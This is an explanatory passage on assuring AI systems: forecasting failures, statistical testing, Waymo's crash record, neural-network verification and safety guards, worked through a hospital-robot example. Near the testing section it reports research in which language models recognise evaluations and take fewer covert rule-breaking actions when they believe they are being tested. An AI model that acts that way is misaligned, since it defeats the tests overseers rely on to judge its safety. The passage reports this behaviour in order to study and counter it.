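Suppose a hospital has 1,000 tasks, of which 100 would fail, and its staff have time to check 200. If the 200 tasks with the highest forecast risk include 80 of the failures, then 20 failures remain among the other 800, a rate of 2.5%. Checking 200 tasks at random would catch about 20 failures and leave the rate at about 10%. Even with the forecasts, 120 of the 200 checks are on tasks that would have succeeded.

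Catching 80 takes a good assessor. The next table assumes that the risk scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width.

| Discrimination | Failures caught in 200 checks | Failure rate on the other 800 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 80 | 2.5% |
| 0.84 (ADeLe's average on familiar tasks) | About 65 | About 4.4% |
| 0.75 (ADeLe's average on new benchmarks) | About 50 | About 6.3% |
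| 0.50 (guessing) | 20 | 10% |

If the number of checks is fixed, only the ranking of tasks by risk matters. If the hospital can choose the number, it should check a task whenever the probability of failure multiplied by the cost of a failure exceeds the cost of a check. If a check costs £2 and a failure costs £20, it should check every task with a risk above 10%. This rule needs well-calibrated probabilities, because if the assessor's estimate is 5% when the true risk is 15%, the hospital would skip tasks that are worth checking.

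### Setting a threshold with conformal prediction

Some owners would rather set the share of failures they catch than the number of checks they run. They can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that can turn almost any score into a threshold with a known error rate.

Suppose the hospital has 99 past failures that it did not use to train its assessor. It sorts their risk scores from lowest to highest and decides to check every new task that scores at least as high as the 20th. The 99 scores divide the range of possible scores into 100 gaps, and if the next failure resembles the old ones, its score is equally likely to land in any of them. Twenty of the gaps lie below the threshold, so the hospital has an 80% chance of checking the task.

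Engineers more often use the method to produce a set of possible answers. When a nurse speaks to the robot, its language model gives each ward a probability. The hospital plays the model n past requests with known destinations and scores each as 1 minus the probability of the correct ward. To miss the correct ward at most a share α of the time, it sets the threshold at the kth smallest score:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

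With 99 requests and an α of 10%, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the set for a new request contains every ward with a probability of at least 15%. The robot leaves if the set contains exactly one ward, and otherwise asks the nurse. The method guarantees that:

P(the set contains the correct ward) ≥ 1 − α

This is true even if the model is badly calibrated, though a poor model produces larger sets, so the robot asks more often. The formula also requires more data for stricter targets. For an error rate of one in 1,000, the hospital needs at least 999 past requests, because with fewer, k is larger than n and no such score exists.

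The guarantee is an average over all requests. Suppose 90% of requests come by day. If the set contains the correct ward for 93% of daytime requests but only 63% of nighttime requests, the overall figure is still 90%. Errors may also be concentrated in the requests where the robot acts alone. If half of all requests produce a set with only one ward, and all the errors fall in that half, the robot goes to the wrong ward on one in five of those trips.

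The method depends on the data being exchangeable, which means that the old and new requests were equally likely to arrive in any order. Ordinary changes break this assumption, such as when the hospital opens a ward, nurses start giving the robot short commands, or the supplier updates the model. Checking can break it too. Once porters take all the risky deliveries, the hospital collects new data only from easy trips and no longer learns whether the robot would have failed on the risky ones. It can reduce this problem by letting the robot attempt a few risky deliveries, chosen at random, with a porter walking beside it.

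### Failures that these forecasts miss

An assessor trained only on whether tasks succeeded or failed predicts the probability of a failure, but not its kind or severity. It may give the same probability for a late box of bandages as for a wrong dose. The hospital could train an assessor on severity instead, but serious failures are rare, so it would have few examples to learn from. It is safer to have a person check every delivery that could cause serious harm, whatever the assessor predicts.

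The outcome of a long sequence of actions is hard to forecast because it depends partly on chance events during the run. If an agent succeeds on a task in four runs out of five, the best forecast from the task's description is an 80% chance of success for every run, which can't identify the run that will fail. Watching the run may help, but the warning signs differ between agents. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* analyzes 9,374 coding runs and reports that an agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but that the relationship often reversed when different agents attempted the same task. A 40-step limit that suits one agent could therefore stop another just before it succeeds.

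These methods also have trouble with new configurations. The method of Ge and colleagues can forecast results for a new pairing of a known model and known supporting software, but not for a model or software that has no past results. Each ADeLe assessor describes one model, so a new model has to answer the questions before anyone can train an assessor for it. The rubrics of Zhou and colleagues cover only text, so the hospital would have to write its own scales for demands such as noise, glare and crowded corridors. After each update to the robots, the hospital should return to checking deliveries at random until it has enough new results to test the old forecasts.

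## Working out how much testing a reliability claim needs

The number of new results needed depends on the failure rate the hospital wants to rule out. A few dozen deliveries will expose a robot that fails one time in ten. But the hospital's limit for collisions that injure someone is one per 100,000 operating hours, and a fleet with twice that rate would still have a 30% chance of going a year without one.

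### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a system has a probability p of failing in any hour, independently of what happens in other hours. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To show that the rate is below p, the tester needs a run so long that a system failing at rate p would complete it only 5% of the time:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 ÷ p

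Statisticians call this 95% confidence, meaning that a system at or above the limit would fail the trial at least 95% of the time. A system that passes does not necessarily have a 95% chance of being below the limit, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the system before the trial.

For the robots, the rule requires 300,000 hours without an injury, which would take the whole fleet five years. Testing against the limit for severe collisions, one per 10 million hours, would take 500 years. Software agents are easier to test because a developer can run many copies at once. An agent limited to one failure per 1,000 tasks needs 3,000 runs without a failure.

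A good system can easily fail such a trial. If the robots were four times safer than the limit, they would still have less than an even chance of five years without an injury. The hospital can allow for some bad luck by planning a longer trial:

| Injuries allowed | Hours needed | Years for the whole fleet | Chance that robots four times safer than the limit pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 5.0 | 47% |
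| 1 | 474,000 | 7.9 | 67% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 10.5 | 79% |

It has to choose a row before the trial starts. If it begins with the first row and moves down one each time somebody gets hurt, unsafe robots get several chances to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

### Rates that testing cannot reach

Aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure condition is one per billion flight hours. Showing through testing that a system meets this limit would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for a single unit or 340 years for a thousand units running at the same time.

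Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no statistical method of the time avoided this problem. Having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking a vote among their outputs does not avoid it either. Experiments had shown that separately written programs often fail on the same inputs, and measuring such a low rate of shared failures takes as much testing as the original claim.

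In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who has seen a system run for a time t without failing, and has no other information, should expect an even chance that it will run for another t without failing. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, that person would first need to see a billion. Anyone who is more confident after a short test must have been very confident before it, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that other kinds of evidence could justify so much confidence. This is one reason engineers split such claims and give part of the job to a simpler guard.

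### Road deaths and the driverless-car record

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock of the research organisation RAND, applied the zero-failure rule to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was lower. That would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

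Measuring the death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Estimating it to within 20% requires data from about 96 deaths, since (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human death rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) cites another RAND figure, 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, but argues that such estimates rely on a bell-curve approximation that is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. Injuries are much easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. For injuries, the zero-failure rule requires about 4 million miles without one.

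Waymo, the company with the longest published record, runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The next table compares their crashes with those expected from average human drivers over the same distance in the same places. The counts are approximate and are calculated from the differences and percentages that Waymo publishes.

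| Worst outcome for anyone in the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Waymo has now driven enough miles to settle all three comparisons statistically. Three serious crashes is a small number, but even if Waymo was lucky, the reduction is likely to be at least 85%.

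Waymo believes it has not driven far enough to compare deaths alone, and it does not publish them as a separate class. A rough calculation supports this view. According to data from an independent study, human drivers on similar streets were involved in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, so about six would be expected over Waymo's distance. That distance would be enough to show a lower rate only if Waymo's cars had been in no more than one fatal crash.

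The same arithmetic applies to results for single cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious injuries for Atlanta, where it has driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two crashes with serious injuries over that distance and would have none 15% of the time, so the figure is weak evidence about Waymo's safety there.

The independent study is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body. The latest peer-reviewed comparison on Waymo's list, by the company's own researchers, covers 56.7 million miles. Teoh and colleagues studied about 50 million miles, up to the end of 2024, and found 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. That rate was 68% below the human rate, and the rate of crashes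 with injuries was 81% below. Some types of crash were too rare to judge. Only three crashes involved cyclists, so the true rate of those crashes could have been anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.7 times the human rate. Waymo's longer record has nine cyclist-injury crashes against 65 expected, which is enough to show that its rate of those crashes is below the human rate.

### Which human drivers?

In these comparisons, crashes by human drivers are harder to count than crashes by driverless cars. US regulators required companies to report even slight contact for most of this period, while people leave about a third of injury crashes unreported. Waymo adds an estimate of the unreported injury crashes to the human figures. Teoh and colleagues instead read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept the 22% that seemed worth reporting to the police.

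These choices greatly affect the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Much of the rest probably comes from location, because Waymo gives more weight to the busy districts where its cars drive most, while Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area. Waymo's cars have a rate of 0.67 in the city, well below both benchmarks, so the claim that they have fewer injury crashes than human drivers seems safe. But the 90% reduction Waymo publishes for the city depends heavily on the method.

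San Francisco also had the weakest result of the three larger cities in the independent study, with a 35% reduction in all reportable crashes compared with 76% in Phoenix. Part of the reason may be that minor crashes in the San Francisco area often go unrecorded, which would make human drivers there look safer than they are. Human drivers in the two areas had similar rates of injury crashes, but the San Francisco area recorded only about half as many crashes of all kinds per mile as Phoenix.

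Empty cars lower Waymo's injury figures because there are fewer people to hurt in a crash. Nearly half of the cars in the 64 crashes were empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless and human crashes that met the same severity threshold. Somebody was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. For occupied driverless cars the figure was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injuries. That is a good defense of the overall result, but it doesn't show how much safer the ride is for a passenger.

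The average driver may also be too low a standard, as Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) complains in its title. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving old cars. Newer cars seem to make little difference. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which injury claims were 92% below those for all drivers and 90% below those for drivers of the latest cars. Nobody has a comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The evidence therefore supports a claim that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on the surface streets of these cities, but not yet a claim about careful drivers, motorways, snow or other companies'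 cars.

### When failures come in clusters

The zero-failure rule assumes that failures are independent, but real failures often have a common cause. If a bad map caused injuries in groups of five, long periods could pass without an injury even when the average rate was too high, so the hospital would need 1.5 million hours of testing rather than 300,000.

Pan and colleagues show how much such irregularity can matter. They analysed 479 disengagements from four companies testing cars in California between December 2017 and November 2019. A disengagement is when a test car leaves self-driving mode, usually because the safety driver takes over. Waymo had the most disengagements, 224, but the fewest per mile, because its cars drove much further than the other companies' cars.

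Pan and colleagues then estimated how each company's rate per mile changed from month to month. Waymo's appeared to fall by about 2% a month. If events arrive independently at a steady rate, the variance of the monthly counts should be about equal to their average. The variance of Waymo's counts was about twice that, so they widened the margin of error by a factor of the square root of two. The widened range ran from a fall of 5% a month to a rise of 1%, and they concluded that the company should keep monitoring rather than report progress. The falls at Cruise (7% a month) and Pony AI (14%) were still clear after the same correction, while Zoox showed no clear trend.

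Clustering could explain the extra variation, but so could changes in the routes or the fleet, and the correction does not identify the cause. Disengagements are also a doubtful measure of safety, because a cautious driver disengages the system more often, and a dangerous manoeuvre is not counted if the driver does not interrupt it.

### Starting with some confidence

An examiner usually knows something about a system before the trial. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini defending the RAND calculation on a mailing list. Strigini agrees that demonstrating acceptable safety takes a very long time if accident-free driving is the only evidence. Other evidence, such as the robots' low weight and the maker's record with earlier models, could shorten the trial.

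Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine earlier evidence with new results. It normally requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which is more than anyone can justify. Strigini and others at City, University of London, developed a version called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the examiner states only what the evidence supports and the calculation uses the worst case for everything else.

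Suppose the hospital's engineers are 90% sure, before the trial, that the robots injure people at most once per million hours. They say nothing about the other 10%. The method assumes that good robots have exactly this rate and that bad robots are only just over the limit of one per 100,000 hours, because those are the bad robots most likely to get through a trial without an injury. After T hours without one:

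odds that the robots meet the limit = (0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^((1/100,000 − 1/1,000,000) × T)

To be 95% sure, the hospital needs odds of 19 to 1, and it starts at 9 to 1. It gets there after 83,000 hours, or about 17 months instead of five years. The answer depends heavily on the starting figure:

| Confidence before the trial | Injury-free hours needed for 95% | Years for the whole fleet |
|---|---|---|
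| 50% | 327,000 | 5.5 |
| 80% | 173,000 | 2.9 |
| 90% | 83,000 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

That table also illustrates the best objection to the method. Few people can tell whether they are 90% or 95% sure, yet that difference changes the testing required by 83,000 hours. The engineers who supply the figure may also work for the company that wants to finish early.

Ignoring the earlier evidence is wasteful, however, so it is better to make the starting figure hard to inflate. An independent examiner can set the figure in writing before the trial and base it on a record, such as how many of the maker's previous models met their targets in service. The examiner must also avoid counting evidence twice, so if earlier trials of these robots helped to produce the 90%, the hours from those trials cannot count towards the 83,000.

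If the robots injured even one person, the method would conclude that they must be bad, because the engineers' statement leaves open the possibility that good robots never injure anyone and the method assumes the worst. To avoid this conclusion, the engineers would have to say more beforehand about how close to perfect the robots could be.

### Making failures happen sooner

Accelerated testing gives a system more chances to fail in less time. Pan and colleagues describe three kinds for AI systems. A tester can run the system more often, give it harder or corrupted inputs, or make its surroundings more difficult. Running all twenty robots day and night would complete the 300,000 hours in about 20 months. The tester could also feed their cameras damaged images or fill a corridor with people.

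Teams can reduce testing the most by testing only the moments when a failure would matter. In the earlier example, a robot needs its emergency brake once in 5,000 hours, and the brake is allowed to fail at most one time in 20. By the zero-failure rule, 60 successful stops in a row are enough to show that the brake meets this limit, and a team could do them in a day. Those stops replace 300,000 hours of testing in the wards, but only for collisions that the brake should prevent. They don't test for other accidents or show whether the robot needs its brake more often than expected.

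Results from harsh conditions need converting before they say anything about ordinary use:

overall failure rate = the sum, over all conditions, of (share of time in the condition × failure rate in it)

If a trial in crowded corridors finds one injury per 2,000 hours, and corridors are crowded 2% of the time, crowded corridors alone account for one injury per 100,000 hours, which is the hospital's limit. If corridors are actually crowded 4% of the time, the robots exceed that limit. The hospital therefore has to measure how often its corridors are crowded as carefully as it measures the robots' injury rate.

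Simulation can recreate events that are too dangerous to stage or too rare to wait for. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about known kinds of crash, but it cannot reveal new kinds that only a driverless car would cause. A simulator also leaves out whatever its makers did not think to include, so testers should replay some real events in it and check that the outcomes match.

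### Conditions, versions and recognised tests

All these methods assume that test conditions represent those in use. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes how the certifier TÜV Austria approaches this. TÜV Austria requires a precise statistical definition of where the system will work, minimum performance levels that depend on the risk, and a statistical test on independent samples from that setting. Its auditors often find poorly defined settings and test data that overlap with the training data. Adding more runs does not make a test representative, because three thousand runs of an agent on ten tasks give good evidence of its reliability on those tasks but very little about how it will do on a new one.

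The methods also assume that the system stays the same. Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine many versions of its software, because dividing them up would leave too few miles for each. This is reasonable for judging the service as a whole, but the total doesn't measure the safety of any single version, and the company assesses each new release separately. If the hospital updates its robots every six months, each version will run for only 30,000 hours. If no one is injured in that time, the hospital can conclude only that the rate is below one injury per 10,000 hours, which is ten times the limit. It can also count hours from earlier versions if it shows that the update could not have made collisions more likely.

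Finally, a system must behave the same way in a test as it does in use. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. Language models can distinguish tests from real use without being programmed to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models could tell test conversations from real ones. The best model had a discrimination score of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

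Recognising a test is a problem only if the model then behaves differently, as some models do. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their written reasoning treated the situation as a test. Experiments that changed this reasoning suggested that the recognition was part of the cause. The effect may be stronger or weaker in newer models, so it needs to be checked for each one.

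More testing cannot correct this error, because tests that the model recognises only measure how it behaves in tests. Testers can make tests harder to distinguish from real use by using real tools and requests recorded from real work. They can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate in service, if enough failures occur to measure both. The hospital could have nurses on shift mix fifty spoken requests with known answers into an ordinary week, and check whether the model is as accurate as it was in the trial.

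## Proving what can be proved and guarding the rest

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a system meets a precise written requirement. A test shows only what the system did in the cases tried, but a proof can cover every case in a stated range, and it holds whether or not a model can tell a test from real use. Formal verification works well for some parts of an AI system and hardly at all for others, so engineers put simpler mechanisms around the parts they cannot prove safe.

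### A bound worked by hand

A neural network is a long series of simple calculations. Consider a tiny one that takes two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, and produces a braking score, y:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose x₁ is between 0.6 and 0.8 and x₂ is between 0.1 and 0.3 whenever a person stands in front of a robot. The robot brakes if y exceeds 0.25, and the engineer wants to prove that it always brakes for a person. Testing a million pairs of readings would still leave infinitely many untested.

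The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which tracks the smallest and largest values each step could produce. Here x₁ − x₂ lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The other sum, x₁ + x₂ − 1, lies between −0.3 and 0.1, which ReLU turns into a value between 0 and 0.1. This gives y a lower bound of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is too low to prove the claim.

But the claim is true because the actual minimum is 0.3. Interval arithmetic combined two worst cases that cannot happen together, since the first occurs only when x₁ is 0.6 and the second only when it is 0.8.

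A better method uses straight lines that keep track of how each step depends on the inputs. When z is between −0.3 and 0.1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.25z + 0.075. Substituting this line for the second ReLU gives:

y ≥ 0.75x₁ − 1.25x₂ + 0.175

The lowest value of the right-hand side is exactly 0.25. The robot needs more than 0.25, so this method only just fails.

Branch-and-bound divides the problem into cases and calculates a bound for each. If x₁ + x₂ is at most 1, the second ReLU is zero, so y = x₁ − x₂, which is at least 0.3. If x₁ + x₂ is more than 1, y = 1 − 2x₂, which is at least 0.4. Every input belongs to one of these cases, so the robot always brakes. A program can also divide the range of inputs, and here interval arithmetic succeeds after one cut, at x₁ = 0.7. If the claim had been false, the search could have found a counterexample, an input for which the robot fails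 to brake.

### Aircraft networks and the 2026 competition

Researchers test these methods on the ACAS Xu benchmark, a set of 45 networks that tell aircraft which way to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero. That allows up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, though good bounds let a program rule out huge groups of them. Researchers check four requirements on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, which makes 186 problems. Some of the first attempts to solve them never finished, and the rest took from seconds to days.

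An annual competition, VNN-COMP, now allows 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu problem. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report how thirteen programs did on this and other benchmarks, with 3,373 problems in the main track. Four of the programs show the range of results:

| Program | Claims proved | Counterexamples found | Share of problems settled | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
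|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN (first place) | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck (second) | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT (fourth) | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| SuperSimple (ninth) | 544 | 1,007 | 46% | 14 |

A company may well settle fewer than 94% of the claims about its own network. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic program, so its score suggests that nearly half of these problems are easy. Even the winner can fail on harder ones. When a researcher gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems about image classifiers, it ran out of time on 5% of them, and on 14% of those about one of the networks.

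Vibecheck's two developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. Its clean record is encouraging, but the organisers usually don't know the right answers beforehand, so a false claim of proof goes unnoticed unless another program finds a counterexample. Some benchmarks therefore include problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples. In the longer term, the organisers want each program to output its proof so that a separate checker can confirm it. Examiners would then have much less reason to care whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier.

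Rounding causes another difficulty, because many verification methods assume exact arithmetic while the robot's chip rounds its results. In the 2026 competition, a program earned full points for a counterexample that worked only within a tolerance of 0.0001, but the counterexample did not count against a program that claimed to have proved the opposite. Both programs could therefore score on the same problem. Engineers can reduce the risk from rounding by proving slightly more than they need, for instance that y exceeds 0.26 when the robot brakes at 0.25.

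### What a proof about a network leaves out

Most of the image benchmarks concern robustness to small changes. One of them is for cameras on indoor robots, and its claims cover camera movements of up to about a hundredth of a millimetre. A hospital robot's camera shakes more than that whenever the robot crosses the threshold of a lift.

Robustness also differs from accuracy. A network that labels every picture "empty corridor" is perfectly robust, because no change to the picture alters its answer.

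Developers can train a network so that its robustness is easier to prove, but they may have to give up some accuracy. Ladner and colleagues give figures for two networks that sort small photographs into ten categories. The first labelled 83.5% of photographs correctly, and for 66.0%, α,β-CROWN could also prove that the label would stay correct if every pixel became slightly lighter or darker. A wider version labelled 85.4% correctly, but the provable share fell to 60.3% and the number of unsettled problems more than doubled. A buyer who needs proofs might well choose the less accurate network.

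Verification is also limited by the size of the network. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes two image classifiers that use the transformer design, as language models do. Their developers kept them to two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, because larger versions would have been too hard to verify. Both classifiers label only about 60% of photographs correctly. Large language models have billions of parameters. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, and some of the claims about it cover changes to only a single pixel.

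One benchmark does concern language. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network then decides, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The proof covers only the small network, not the language model, and only a range of numbers around some known paraphrases. A new paraphrase may fall outside that range.

All these proofs concern a single pass from input to output. A robot's movements change what its sensors detect next, so a proof that it brakes for a person does not show that it will stop in time. Sasaki (2026) describes a separate competition for this harder problem, in which programs must verify the network together with the machine it controls.

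### Checking every choice an agent can make

Engineers can prove more about a system when people have written its decision-making as explicit rules. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins and colleagues, 2018) recommends giving the main decisions to a rational agent, a program with explicit goals and beliefs that can explain why it chose one action over another. Engineers can verify such a program by model checking, in which a computer checks a requirement against every possible run of the program.

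Suppose a hospital robot's decision program keeps track of five yes-or-no facts: whether the next ward is closed, the lift is working, an emergency team is nearby, the order is urgent and the box is locked. Those facts have 32 combinations. With 40 places on the map, there are 1,280 possible situations, and a computer can follow every route between them. The hospital might want to prove this requirement:

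Always: if the robot believes that a ward is closed, it does not choose to enter that ward.

The model checker might find a violation in which the robot plans a route through Ward 7, the ward closes while the robot is in the lift, and the program never rechecks the route. An ordinary test would expose this mistake only if somebody happened to close the ward at the right moment. The model checker lists the steps that lead to the violation, so the programmer can correct the rule and run the check again.

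Because the robot's beliefs and goals are explicit, requirements can also cover its reasons. The hospital could require that the robot abandon a delivery only because it believes the route is unsafe. Fisher and colleagues think certification sometimes has to consider why a system acted, as with the car that speeds because it has the wrong limit stored. Model checking also helps an investigator find the cause of an incident. If the robot enters a closed ward despite the proof, it most likely had a false belief, so the investigator should start with the sensors and the hospital's list of closed wards.

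*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems for Safe Use* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous places, says that rule-based agents are likely to be easier to verify than machine learning. It compares the choice between them to picking a programming language for safety-critical software, where ease of verification is an important factor. This is a good reason to use explicit rules wherever somebody can write them. But nobody has managed to write reliable rules for recognising a person in a camera image, so most robots also need some machine learning.

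The language model that interprets the nurses' spoken instructions has no list of beliefs for a model checker to examine. Engineers can still prove that the software filtering its output passes on only an approved ward or a request to repeat the instruction. They cannot prove that the robot will go to the ward the nurse wanted, so the hospital has to measure how often the model picks the wrong one.

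Every such proof covers only the written requirement and the modelled world. The 1,280 situations do not include, for example, a bed left across the corridor. According to Fisher, Collins and colleagues, no finite model can describe the real world accurately, and any simplified one is likely to be wrong somewhere. The 2021 white paper therefore recommends combining proofs with simulation and physical tests. Proofs are precise but may simplify the world, physical tests are realistic but cover few cases, and simulation falls between the two.

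The robot can also check some of the proof's assumptions as it works. If a proof assumes that a sensor reports 20 times a second and the rate drops to 10, the robot can slow down or call a porter.

### The Simplex design

A guard is useful when engineers cannot prove that the AI component is safe but can recognise danger and respond to it with something simpler. The Simplex design is a standard way to build one. For a robot, it works as follows:

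1. The complex controller, in this case an AI planner, proposes the next movement.
2. A monitor calculates whether a simple fallback could still prevent a collision after that movement.
3. If it could, the switching rule sends the movement to the wheels. If not, the rule gives control to the fallback.
4. The fallback brakes until the robot stops. It is simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly.
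5. Once the path has been clear for a set time, the switching rule returns control to the planner.

The switch has to happen while the fallback can still succeed. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and they then reduce the speed by 1.5 metres per second every second. A person may be walking towards the robot at 1.5 metres per second. The guard has to allow for how far each of them moves before the robot stops, and for one more check:

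| Speed and floor | Robot's movement | Person's movement | One more check | Guard must brake at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s, dry | 1.05 m | 1.80 m | 0.30 m | 3.15 m |
| 0.75 m/s, dry | 0.34 m | 1.05 m | 0.23 m | About 1.6 m |
| 1.5 m/s, wet, with half the braking | 1.80 m | 3.30 m | 0.30 m | 5.40 m |

Engineers could prove that a guard which brakes at 3.15 metres always stops the robot in time on a dry floor. On a wet floor the same guard would brake far too late, even though the proof would still be correct, so the hospital's claim limits the robots to dry floors. The table shows that the planner should slow the robot near people, because the guard would constantly stop a robot travelling at full speed in a busy corridor.

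Automatic emergency braking in cars is probably the most familiar guard. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, report that some self-driving cars use a similar system as a backup. They also cite American Automobile Association tests on ordinary cars, in which the systems of the time helped prevent rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. A guard protects only against the dangers it can detect. One American study sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and braking for an obstacle ahead would help with only some of them.

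### The hospital's guard

The hospital's limit is one injuring collision per 100,000 operating hours. Suppose that a new AI planner heads for a person once per 100 hours, and that the guard fails to stop the robot one time in 1,000. If every miss injures someone:

injuries per hour = how often the planner heads for a person × P(guard misses, given that the planner is heading for a person)

1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1/100,000

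This just meets the target, though it leaves no allowance for other accidents.

Both figures are much easier to measure than the injury rate. The fleet runs for about 5,000 hours a month, so a month's records should contain about 50 occasions when the planner steered a robot toward somebody. The zero-failure rule requires about 3,000 staged trials of the guard without a miss, which would take a month at 100 trials a day with a padded dummy. To show the same injury rate directly, the hospital would have to run the robots for 300,000 hours without an injury.

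The second figure is reliable only if the trials resemble the real encounters. Suppose the hospital stages all 3,000 in ordinary corridors, but a tenth of the real encounters happen at glass doors, where sunlight dazzles the sensor and the guard misses one person in 50:

0.9 × 1/1,000 + 0.1 × 1/50 = 0.0029

The robots would then injure 2.9 people per 100,000 hours, nearly three times the target. A trial with the right mix would have included 300 encounters at glass doors and produced about six misses there. The hospital should record where the planner steers robots toward people before deciding where to hold the trials.

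More than a tenth of the encounters could easily happen at glass doors. If the planner and the guard use the same sensor, the sunlight that blinds the guard may also cause the planner to send the robot toward someone. If a third of the encounters happened there, the rate would be more than seven times the target. The hospital could keep the robots away from those doors or give the guard a second sensor that sunlight does not affect.

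A guard can also stop the robot for no reason. If each robot made one false stop per operating hour and needed a porter to restart it, the porters would get about 164 calls a day and would soon look for a way to switch the guard off.

### Trusting the AI or the system around it

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two approaches to assurance. In what they call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers try to gain confidence in the AI component itself through careful training, analysis and testing. In the dependability perspective, engineers trust the AI as little as possible and rely on simpler components around it. Bloomfield and Rushby favour dependability because traditional assurance requires people to understand a critical component almost completely, which they consider infeasible for machine learning.

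Understanding a component also makes its test results more valuable. With no other information, 1,000 hours without a failure give only an even chance of another 1,000. If engineers are already 95% confident that the system contains no dangerous faults, Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that it is likely to run for another 10,000 hours without failing. Engineers can have that kind of confidence in a simple guard before testing it, but Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that they can have it in a neural network.

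Many systems combine the two approaches. The hospital's calculation depends on a guard, but it also assumes that the AI planner will send a robot toward people only once per 100 hours. If an update doubled that rate, the injury rate would double too, even though the guard had not changed. A pure dependability argument could not use the planner's figure. The guard would have to keep people safe however badly the planner performed, perhaps by limiting the robots to a speed at which a collision could not hurt anyone.

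Some jobs allow a guard that is almost independent of the AI. If a drone is safe anywhere inside a fixed area, the guard needs only a conventional navigation system to detect the boundary and a conventional autopilot to turn the drone back. Designers can also change the job to make such a guard possible. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest running an autonomous shuttle bus on its own track, where it would no longer need AI to interpret traffic.

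### When the guard needs AI too

A self-driving car in ordinary traffic is much harder to guard. A simple program can check whether a planned manoeuvre would hit another vehicle, but it needs the vehicles' positions, which usually come from AI. If the AI has missed a pedestrian, the program will approve a path that hits them.

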